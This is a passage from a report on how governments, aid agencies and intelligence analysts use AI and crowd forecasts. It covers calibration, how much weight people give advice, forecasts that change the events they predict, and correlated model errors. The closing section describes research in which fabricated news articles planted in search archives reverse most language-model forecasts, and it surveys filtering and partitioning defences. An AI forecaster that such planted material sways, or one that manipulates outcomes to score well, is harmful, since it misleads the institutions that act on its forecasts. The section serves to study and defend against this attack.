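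Government buyers have reason to ask sellers for evidence. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) raises the possibility that a seller exaggerated its ability to predict world events. A useful customer reference would include the date of the forecast, what the customer had planned to do before seeing it, and what the customer did instead.

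### Making a forecast harder to ignore

Senior people rarely plan around a single number such as 63%. They tend to think about a few possible futures and the points at which they would have to make a decision, so one proposal is to put forecasts inside a written scenario. The Swift Centre's human forecasters have done something similar. Swift's *Client Case Studies* says that one client put its forecasts into a paper that circulated widely and strengthened the client's influence. This is evidence that organisations will use forecasts to persuade others, which is easier than getting organisations to change their own plans. For a named client, Metrea Aerospace, Swift's forecasters joined the company's risk experts in a temporary team. Working together may make the experts more willing to accept the result, but Swift's description of the process can't establish that, because Swift is selling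 the service.

Scenarios can also give readers a less accurate sense of how likely an outcome is. If a story has four steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 41% chance. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, even though it makes the story easier to picture. Printing the probability beside each scenario would at least show readers how likely it is.

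Another proposal is to name someone who must respond to the forecast. Google had a version of this. Its managers reviewed progress on their goals every quarter, and the staff market's prices appeared on the home page of its internal website, so the executive with the unfilled job would have found it awkward to say nothing. The four markets that managers closed or restricted suggest that the person who must respond also shouldn't be able to switch the forecasts off.

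*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a case that shows how little a warning does by itself. In 2014 the British Ministry of Justice handed the supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them by results, without a pilot. The number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and machine forecasts might have given an earlier sign of failure. But probation staff had objected from the start, and in 2016 a parliamentary committee warned that the payment model couldn't work. The ministry favoured a forecast of £10.4 billion in economic benefits.

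Institutions use forecasts more readily when an existing process already has a place for them. Israel's finance ministry needs a revenue figure before it can write a budget, and Ford needs a sales figure before it can order parts. In both cases, a better forecast can replace a worse one without anyone having to set up a new meeting or admit a mistake. There is much less evidence that it helps to add forecasts to tools where staff previously had none. Google displayed its prediction market prices prominently on its home page, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz could offer only an anecdote about their effect.

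### Money that moves when the forecast does

Aid agencies have gone furthest in deciding in advance how they will act on a forecast. In forecast-based finance, an agency studies past disasters to find a forecast that gives useful warning. It then chooses a threshold, plans what it will do if the forecast crosses it, and gets a donor to commit the money. When that happens, the agency carries out the plan without debating again whether the danger is real.

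The United Nations used this method in Bangladesh in 2020, with about \$5 million set aside for floods on the Jamuna river. Agencies would prepare if a global flood model gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. They would act if Bangladesh's own flood centre then forecast, five days ahead, that the river would rise at least 0.85 metres above its danger level. Both conditions were met in July. The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about \$53, to each of more than 23,000 households.

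*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that didn't. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison households received no transfer, so the 36% combines the benefit of getting the money with the benefit of getting it early. Still, the study measured what happened after a forecast triggered a decision, and sellers of machine forecasts can't show a comparable measurement.

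Several features of the case made the rule easy to accept. A gauge measures the river, so nobody can dispute whether it flooded. The payments cost roughly \$1.2 million in total. A well-calibrated forecast of 50% is a false alarm half the time, but even then the money would have gone to poor families who could use it. A ministry that cancels a computer system on a false alarm gets much less for its money.

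The same approach could work for many smaller decisions. A hospital could agree to book extra nurses whenever the chance of a severe flu week goes above 30%. The machine forecasts would first have to be calibrated on that kind of question. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, for example 60% for an event whose real chance is 85%. If a model gave 32% when the real chance was 20%, the hospital would book the nurses when it had meant to wait. Bridgewater corrects for this with a statistical adjustment that moves forecasts away from 50%. A user would need to check the correction and the threshold each time the supplier changed the model.

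### Whether people follow a machine's advice

Most decisions will never have an automatic trigger, so much depends on how far people move when they see a forecast. Psychologists measure this by asking for an estimate, showing some advice and asking again. The weight a person gives the advice is

$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

An official who starts with an estimate of 30%, sees a machine forecast of 6% and moves to 24% has given the forecast a weight of 0.25, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

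Early experiments seem to conflict on whether people are willing to rely on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let some people see a statistical model's forecasts, including its mistakes, before choosing whether to rely on the model or a human. Those people were less likely than others to choose the model, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person.

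Both findings can be true, since people may start out trusting an algorithm and then lose that trust too quickly when they see it make a mistake. This is a particular problem for probabilities, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% forecasts will look wrong one time in five. Institutions employ many professionals who make forecasts regularly, and Logg and colleagues found that such professionals relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

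*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later study by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An institution could therefore encourage staff to use forecasts by letting them make adjustments. It could record both the original and adjusted forecasts to learn whether the adjustments help.

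Experiments with language models are more relevant to the new systems. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer forecasting questions with the help of a chatbot. One version followed good forecasting practice, and another was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. People with either version were about a quarter more accurate than a control group, whose older chatbot gave no numerical forecasts. So people did use the advice, but the good version wasn't clearly more useful than the flawed one. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the gains were 41% with the good version and 29% with the flawed one. The participants weren't responsible for a budget or accountable to a minister, so the study provides little evidence of how they would treat unwelcome advice at work.

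An institution can measure how much weight its staff give machine forecasts by recording their estimates before and after they see the machine's. If the official and the machine make independent, unbiased errors, with mean squared errors of $s$ and $m$ respectively, the best weight for the machine's forecast is $s/(s+m)$, which is 0.5 when they are equally accurate. An official who starts at 30% and sees a machine forecast of 6% should then move to 18%. If a precaution is worth buying only when the risk is above 20%, an official who moves only to 24% will still buy it, even though the combined estimate of 18% would justify cancelling it.

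## Forecasting aids for intelligence analysts and foresight units

Governments employ intelligence analysts and foresight units to think about what might happen. Intelligence analysts work from incomplete information, some of it secret, to explain events and judge what will follow. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation counts more than 1,700 of them across government. Foresight units look further ahead and usually describe several possible futures without ranking them. Analysts already express probabilities in words, while foresight units mostly avoid giving probabilities on purpose, so machine forecasts would fit into the two jobs differently.

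### Probabilities in set phrases

US analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US phrase | Range | British phrase | Approximate range |
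|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | 1–5% | remote chance | up to 5% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| likely | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
| very likely | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% or more |

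Both countries treat confidence, meaning how solid the evidence and reasoning are, as separate from likelihood. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that an event has only an even chance of happening. ICD 203 doesn't allow analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

The British guidance recommends words over numbers because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look more precise than it is. But words can hide differences that affect a decision. The health ministry that depends on one overseas factory should buy its stockpile if the chance of a severe shortage is above 10%. On the US scale, 6% and 14% are both "very unlikely", so the ministry couldn't decide from that phrase alone.

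Analysts don't always keep to the official scales for expressing uncertainty. Dhami (2018) found that they use many different expressions, leave out some of the official ones, and may give others a different meaning. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the US scale restrictive and recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". An analyst with a machine forecast of 14% could write the matching phrase from the scale and keep the number beside it, which would let someone score the judgment later.

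### Crowd forecasting inside government

In 2010 IARPA and an ODNI office opened a prediction market on the US intelligence agencies' classified network. People traded with points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before funding ran out in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

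Samotin and her colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Stastny and Lehner, which found the market more accurate than the agencies' own reports. Stastny and Lehner put 99 forecasts from 41 reports to the market as questions. Because the reports expressed their forecasts in words, they asked experienced analysts to read each report and say what probability it implied for each question. The market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points on average, and the analysts' readings missed by 42.

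Some of that gap may come from how people read the reports rather than from the forecasts in them. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities they inferred from the same report differed by 50 points or more. In a reanalysis of the data, the five readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's. So the study is better evidence that people struggle to get a probability out of a written report than that a crowd beats a good analyst. The market was not especially well calibrated, since only four of the 15 events with a market probability of 60–80% happened.

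Britain opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for officials, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that in its first year 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. They could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. The tournament belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets British analysts' standards. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration*, the two programmes also shared questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, in a round that closed in January 2024. Many officials will evidently make forecasts when given a site for it, but participation figures don't measure whether those forecasts improved any assessment.

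### Why analysts and managers resisted

One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees estimated that only 10–20 finished US intelligence reports ever cited the classified market. That is one citation for every 10,000–20,000 forecasts. IARPA also funded the tournament that produced the superforecasters, but none of the interviewees knew of a finished report that used its forecasts.

The researchers spoke to 25 national security professionals in 2021 and 2022 about how such programmes could become permanent. They sorted the answers by explanation, and an answer could fit more than one.

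| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

The political problems began with who owned the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose job is research. No agency was responsible for bringing new methods into everyone's reports. Some interviewees also thought the market threatened people's standing, because it gave a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's and created a record of who had been wrong. One former analyst had assumed that the people using it were "bored" and "did not have an actual job". Other interviewees said that policymakers rarely face a choice that depends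 on whether a risk is 20% or 40%.

These interviewees all knew about crowd forecasting, and most had some connection with the researchers or earlier forecasting projects, so the percentages may not hold for analysts in general. The percentages also measure opinions about why the market failed, and those opinions can be wrong.

A machine forecaster would remove some of the obstacles. One interviewee complained that policymakers struggled to interpret the market's numbers without the reasoning behind them, and an AI system can supply reasons. Analysts can also consult it privately, without competing against colleagues. But someone still has to own the system and pay for it after the research money runs out, and scored forecasts still leave a record of mistakes.

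Many interviewees thought a senior champion would solve much of this. If an official who controls a budget asks to see the forecast, analysts will include it. Sixty percent of interviewees also favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents thought analysts would treat the requirement as a formality. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, aims to settle ownership by giving ODNI a new crowd-forecasting programme. A federally funded research centre would work with agencies on the questions, and the forecasts would go into briefings that officials already receive.

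### Five jobs for a machine

A single probability is only a small part of what an analyst needs. ICD 203 also requires analysts to consider alternatives, identify warning signs, describe their sources clearly and explain when their judgments change. Much of this is repetitive work that AI could do cheaply.

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether a country's army will attempt a coup in the next year. An AI system could start with a base rate, which is how often coups have been attempted in similar cases. Among 60 comparable cases, each covering one country for one year, it might find six attempts, or 10%. A looser definition of "comparable" might give nine attempts in 150 cases, or 6%. The system can show how the rate changes with the definition, but the analyst may know better which cases resemble this one. An older tool, Human Forest, divided the work similarly. Schoenegger and colleagues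 report that it let people define their own comparison groups and look up rates in historical databases, and that these people forecast better than statistical models.

The machine could then watch for warning signs every day. Suppose the president suddenly replaces several army commanders, which happens before 60% of coup attempts and in 10% of other years. Starting from 10%, the odds of an attempt become

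$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.60}{0.10}=\frac{2}{3},$$

which is a probability of 40%. No analyst has time to check hundreds of such signs each morning. But 200 signs that each have a 1% daily chance of a false alarm will produce about two false alarms a day, so the system should alert the analyst only when a sign moves the forecast substantially. Analysts should also help choose the signs, since Reber and colleagues found that models were poor at naming in advance the points on which their own forecasts would differ.

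The next step is to compare rival hypotheses. The president may have replaced the commanders because of a plot or a corruption inquiry. An agency could assign one agent to each explanation, to make the case for it and list evidence that would distinguish it from the other, such as whether the dismissed officers face charges. Xu describes research in which groups of different models became more accurate after deliberating, while groups of copies of one model did not. Giving each participant different evidence also reduced herding. An agency would therefore do better with models from several developers than with copies of one model.

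Analysts can also use a machine to check a draft for weaknesses before a manager sees it. It could flag a sentence such as "if the army were to split, violence might follow", which the British guidance discourages because it hints at a judgment without making one. It could also look for assumptions that the whole argument depends on. PHIA asks analysts to separate judgments based on information from those based only on assumptions, and to understand what follows if an assumption is wrong.

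Cheap AI may help most with checking consistency, because nobody rereads everything an agency has published. Suppose one team writes that the army is "unlikely" to overthrow the government this year, which means a 20–45% chance on the US scale. Another writes that the government is "almost certain" to survive the year, which leaves at most a 5% chance that it falls for any reason. At least one of these estimates is wrong. AI could also check several years of old reports to count how often events that analysts called "likely" took place. A figure of 40% would suggest that the analysts had overestimated the chances of such events, a pattern that no single report could reveal.

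### Forecasts for people who don't rank futures

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, is a typical piece of foresight work, with five scenarios for the future of AI. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task and competition takes priority over safety. Departments use the scenarios to check whether a policy would still work under different conditions.

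The office first used this method to develop a set of scenarios in 2023. Staff and more than 70 experts chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and the experts voted for a final five from the remaining 13. The 2026 edition uses six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, who has access to it and how many jobs it displaces.

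It gives no likelihoods because, the office argues, calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, and the real future may mix several of them. Nobody could score a 30% forecast for "Slow Burn", because nobody could say whether that scenario had happened.

A machine forecaster can still predict the measurable parts of a scenario. For example, the office cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI could complete in about half of attempts grew from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Staff could choose a few such measures for each scenario, as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology did with its scenarios for 2025. A system could update the forecasts every week and alert departments when events seem to be moving towards a scenario they have not prepared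 for.

Foresight staff have good reason to worry that a busy department may stop thinking about "Take-Off" once its warning signs are given low probabilities, even though an unlikely disaster can still deserve a plan. But without likelihoods, a department with money to prepare for only two of the five scenarios will still rank them, probably on intuition. It could first test its policies against all five, and look at the forecasts only when it has to divide the money.

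### Whether the person still adds accuracy

In early research on whether machines could help people forecast, IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition gave people access to statistical models' predictions. *AI-Augmented Predictions* notes that one system from the competition, which combined human and model forecasts, outperformed its human-only baseline.

The 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues tested language-model assistants, and even the deliberately poor one made people about a quarter more accurate than the control group. This is surprising because the poor assistant forecast badly on its own. When asked directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023, it gave a number that was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. People may have ignored its wildest numbers and gained from discussing the questions, but the experiment can't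 show this. Both assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo without internet access, so the result comes from a time when language models were usually less accurate forecasters than people.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, so it is more useful to ask whether a person can improve on the AI's forecast. Ming (2026) tested this in a pilot with students and other adults in Berkeley, reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Teams of three discussed live Polymarket questions, with or without an AI model, and each member then gave a forecast. Ming afterwards grouped the participants who had AI by how they had used it.

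| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used AI to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Thirty-three of the 42 people with AI were in groups that did worse than the models alone. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The average score across all 42 works out at about 0.136, only slightly better than the average for people without AI. The nine who reasoned with the model did well, but they scored slightly worse than the market, contrary to Ming's claim that they matched or beat it. Nine people in teams of three are too few to show that their way of working caused their success. They scored higher than the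 others on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other points of view, so they might have done well anyway.

Other recent work also finds little gain from combining human and AI forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared human and AI predictions of how new ventures would do, and combining the best person's predictions with the best model's gave no improvement. The predictions were combined only after they were made, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from working together. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) offers a reason for the lack of improvement. In one test on ForecastBench questions, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.985, even though the researchers had prompted the model to reason differently from people. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts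 multiplies the mean squared error by $(1+\rho)/2$. At 0.985, averaging reduces the error by less than 1%. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

Good Judgment points to a case where people did better. The Financial Times compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did no better than the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but raising a 92% market forecast to 100% improves the average Brier score only if such events happen more than 96% of the time. Good Judgment sells these forecasters' work and keeps people involved in all its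 client work.

When a forecast relies on public information, an ordinary user who adjusts a strong system's number will probably not make it more accurate, and may make it worse. Exceptional forecasters may still improve it, as may intelligence analysts who have information the system lacks.

### Secret sources, visible sources and lost skills

A commercial forecasting system can't read secret reports. The question may also be secret, since asking about a coup in a particular country reveals to the supplier what the agency is worried about. An agency could run a model on its own classified network, but someone would have to bring in the public news. The people Samotin and colleagues interviewed disagreed over a similar choice for crowd forecasting. Of the 18 who gave a view, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, three wanted only a classified one, and six wanted both.

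One solution is to forecast in two steps. A system outside the classified network first makes a forecast from public information, with the sensitive question hidden among many others. The analyst then adjusts that forecast for the secret evidence. Suppose the public forecast of a coup attempt is 10%, and an agent inside the army sends a report that would be three times as likely if officers were planning one than if they weren't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. Anyone can check the first step, and colleagues with clearance can debate the factor of three. The analyst must check that the secret source isn't repeating what newspapers have already printed, or the same evidence will count twice.

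Analysts must also show where a judgment comes from. Under ICD 203, they must describe how credible their sources are and whether deception is possible, and one of Samotin's interviewees thought analysts might have used the classified market more if its output had been easier to cite. A machine forecast can come with hundreds of citations, but forty articles that repeat one news agency's story amount to one source, and an adversary may have planted that story. Analysts therefore need to trace the few most important claims back to their original sources. However, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a British study, warns that analysts who don't use AI may miss important patterns and fall short of the standard of covering all relevant information.

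Analysts who rely on a machine may also become worse at forecasting without it. Ming's pilot was too short to measure this, but a separate group of 30 people tried a model that asked them questions and withheld its answers. Thirty percent of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main group. The people who would otherwise have adopted the AI's answer scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI, so people can use a machine's answers without learning to produce them. Users disliked the questioning model, rating it about 1 or 2 out of 10.

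An agency could test whether the system weakens analysts' forecasting skills by giving it to a random half of its new analysts and asking all of them to forecast without it a year later. If those who had used the system do worse, the agency could set aside some questions each month for analysts to forecast without it.

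## How reliance on forecasts can make them worse

Relying on machine forecasts can leave analysts out of practice. The forecasts themselves can also become less accurate or less useful as more institutions use them. People who read a forecast may act on it and change the outcome. Institutions that use similar systems will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, and anyone who wants to mislead them all needs to manipulate only a few systems.

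### Forecasts that change the event

Suppose a newspaper publishes a machine forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. Some readers will withdraw theirs if the number is high. If the published probability is $p$ and the true risk becomes $0.1+0.8p$, publishing 10% raises the risk to 18%. Publishing 18% raises it to about 24%, and the corrections continue until they reach 50%, the only number that is still true once readers have seen it:

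$$p=0.1+0.8p \quad\text{gives}\quad p=0.5.$$

A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the chance of the event after the forecast is published. Its value depends on how strongly people react. If only a few customers read the newspaper, so that publishing a forecast of $p$ makes the risk $0.1+0.05p$, the self-consistent forecast is 10.5%. A system that is harmless with a small audience could therefore be dangerous with a large one.

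A warning can reduce the risk it forecasts. Suppose people take precautions when they hear that an epidemic may overload the hospitals, so that the risk is $0.6-0.5p$, where $p$ is the published forecast. Publishing 60% lowers the risk to 30%, while publishing 30% leaves it at 45%. The self-consistent forecast, which matches the risk after publication, is 40%.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that if the true chance of an event changes smoothly with the published forecast, some forecast must remain correct after it is published (described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). The true chance can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some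 point in that range. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning as "performative prediction", in which a model's forecasts affect the data later used to retrain it. If the influence is weak enough, and some technical conditions hold, repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the data its own use produces, although a different model might have done better on the data that its use would have produced.

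If people react suddenly to a forecast, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once they have reacted. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. If distancing always works and a wave always comes without it, a wave comes only when the forecast is 50% or lower. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who can randomise can still be calibrated. In this example, the forecaster could publish 50% or 51% at random, and a wave would come about half the time, roughly matching the forecasts. But these forecasts would be useless for telling one potential wave from another.

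More than one forecast can also be self-consistent, meaning that it would be accurate if published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank-run example with three such forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. A newspaper could publish 10% or 90% and be right either way, but the bank would probably survive only if the forecast were 10%.

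Ordinary scoring makes this worse. In the first bank example, publishing the self-consistent 50% gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, the worst of any number that could be published. Publishing either 0% or 100% gives 0.10, although each is wrong by ten percentage points, and publishing 100% raises the risk of a run to 90%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise finds that the usual scores can reward forecasters for manipulating events. A system trained only on questions that have already resolved can't learn to manipulate events this way, because its answers can't affect the outcomes. The danger arises if developers reward a system for its scores on live, published forecasts.

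Chan proposes a different class of scoring rules. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one. They also prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

A good warning can also score badly because people acted on it. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance of serious flood damage, a ministry strengthens its defences, and the risk falls to 10%. The warning now has an expected Brier score of 0.34, where lower is better, which is worse than a forecast of 50% would get. A rival system that said 10% would have an expected score of 0.09, even though a ministry that believed it would have done nothing and faced a 60% risk. A ministry that chose its supplier by Brier score would therefore choose the rival. Retraining can cause a similar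 error, since a model trained on many cases where warning signs were followed by no disaster may learn to treat the signs as harmless. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes more generally that acting on predictions can degrade a model's later performance.

The ministry could instead ask for two forecasts, one of the chance of a flood if it strengthens the defences and one of the chance if it doesn't. Boeken and colleagues show that publishing the forecasts changes neither probability if they affect the outcome only through the decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome. The forecasts would be 10% with stronger defences and 60% without. If the ministry strengthened the defences, a dry year would count in favour of the system. But nobody could check the 60%, so a forecaster could misstate it to steer the decision, as a trader can in a decision market. Forecasting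 only a short time ahead avoids some of the problem, because new policies have little time to take effect.

An institution could also seal some forecasts until the outcomes are known and then score them as usual. A sealed forecast can't warn anyone, so this suits questions where a warning would be of little use. Sealing a random half of the forecasts, as in the proposed test of Véliz's "veiled command" effect, would also show how much publication changes events in practice, which theorems and simulations can't show.

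### The same mistake many times over

Averaging several forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel. If $n$ forecasts are equally accurate and any two errors have correlation $r$, the variance of the average error, as a share of one forecast's variance, is

$$r+\frac{1-r}{n}.$$

Averaging ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 leaves 73% of the error variance of a single forecast, and averaging a thousand would still leave 70%. Averaging two forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 leaves 65%, so two fairly independent systems can be more useful than ten similar ones.

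In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts would remove only about 15% of the variance. Spiro cites earlier research that put the correlation between people's errors at 0.1–0.3.

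The 0.77 figure overstates how far the models share faults, because even two perfect forecasters would make the same errors when outcomes are surprising. All three models gave "Yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Chance is unlikely to explain a bias that large over 568 questions, and averaging the models' forecasts wouldn't remove it. These were older models without access to search, so current systems may have different biases.

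*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It uses multiple-choice questions, which avoids the problem of surprising outcomes. Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer, shared an architecture, or were more accurate. If this pattern holds for forecasting, the best systems' errors may become more alike as the systems improve.

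A mixed group of models can still do well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. The study used only 31 questions and didn't establish whether differences between the models explained the result.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic (2026) used five models to forecast 113 Metaculus questions. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination took two from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1,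 because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but its forecasts were less like the other models'.

The gain is modest, and the researchers picked the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, which biases its score upward. They also gave all the models the same research. An institution might gain more by letting each model search separately, since separate evidence reduced herding in the work Xu describes.

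Close agreement between commercial systems, as on Alexander's question about respiratory infections, is only weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of making its own serious mistake, such as misreading the question, and there is a separate 10% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption. One system alone then has a 19% chance of being badly wrong. If two systems agree, and separate mistakes would have produced different answers, the chance falls to 10%. Agreement from another eight wouldn't lower it further, because the false assumption would affect them all. An institution can check on resolved questions whether its systems were more accurate when they agreed.

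People can provide a more independent check on AI forecasts if they don't get their own forecasts from the same models. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the shift was no longer statistically significant after Spiro allowed for both the crowd's forecasts and the models' answers moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

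### Material planted for the systems to find

Systems that search the news can also share an error because someone planted it. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested forecasters built on small open models on 500 resolved questions, using a private archive of 17.4 million news articles. A single fabricated article moved 56% of the forecasts it contradicted across the 50% mark. About 12% crossed it when the researchers simply ran the system again. Several false reports raised the forecast that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. The market price was 9%, and Tether stayed solvent.

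Stronger models are vulnerable too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five models from different developers. After reading a fabricated article, the models reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that the article contradicted. On prediction-market questions, which were given to four of the models, the rate was 74%. Genuine articles changed the models' decisions much less often. The four models' rates on the prediction-market questions were all between 73% and 77%, so buying from several developers gives little protection if all their systems read the same false story.

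Forecasting systems that research more thoroughly may be more easily misled by false articles. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt Bridgewater's and xAI's systems from published descriptions and let them search a private archive containing a false article. On stock questions, the two systems found the article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. On political questions, they reversed 63% and 74% of the forecasts that the article contradicted. The archives held only a few thousand passages each, so a false article would probably be harder to find on the open web. The companies' own versions may also have protections that the researchers couldn't copy.

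A good average score can hide the effect of false articles. On the stock questions, the models predicted the right direction 48% of the time without the false articles and 52% with them, a difference that could be chance. But when a false article pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. An institution with 10,000 forecasts would be even less likely to notice if an attacker had targeted only the three that mattered to the attacker.

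A planted story can also cause the event it predicts. In the first bank example, someone who pushes the published forecast from 50% to 90% raises the true risk of a run to 82%. If the bank then fails, the forecast will get an excellent score.

One defence is to have a model remove suspicious articles. In Zhang and Stadie's test, this filtering cut reversals from 74% to 23%, but it also removed 34% of the genuine passages, because a model can't easily tell surprising news from invented news. Another defence divides the archive into separate parts, makes a forecast from each and takes the median forecast, so that one false article can affect only one forecast. Lu and Zhang found that a similar method, with one forecast per article, also made their system more accurate when nobody was attacking it, lowering its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222.

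Both studies found that determined attackers could get around the defences they tested. Zhang and Stadie's two defences worked better together, but the combination needed 48 model calls per forecast and changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack, compared with 9% from rerunning the undefended system. Dividing up the archive also requires control over it, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have. Limiting searches to trusted publishers helps only if the system can verify who published an article, because the models in Lu and Zhang's test reacted just as strongly whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure site.

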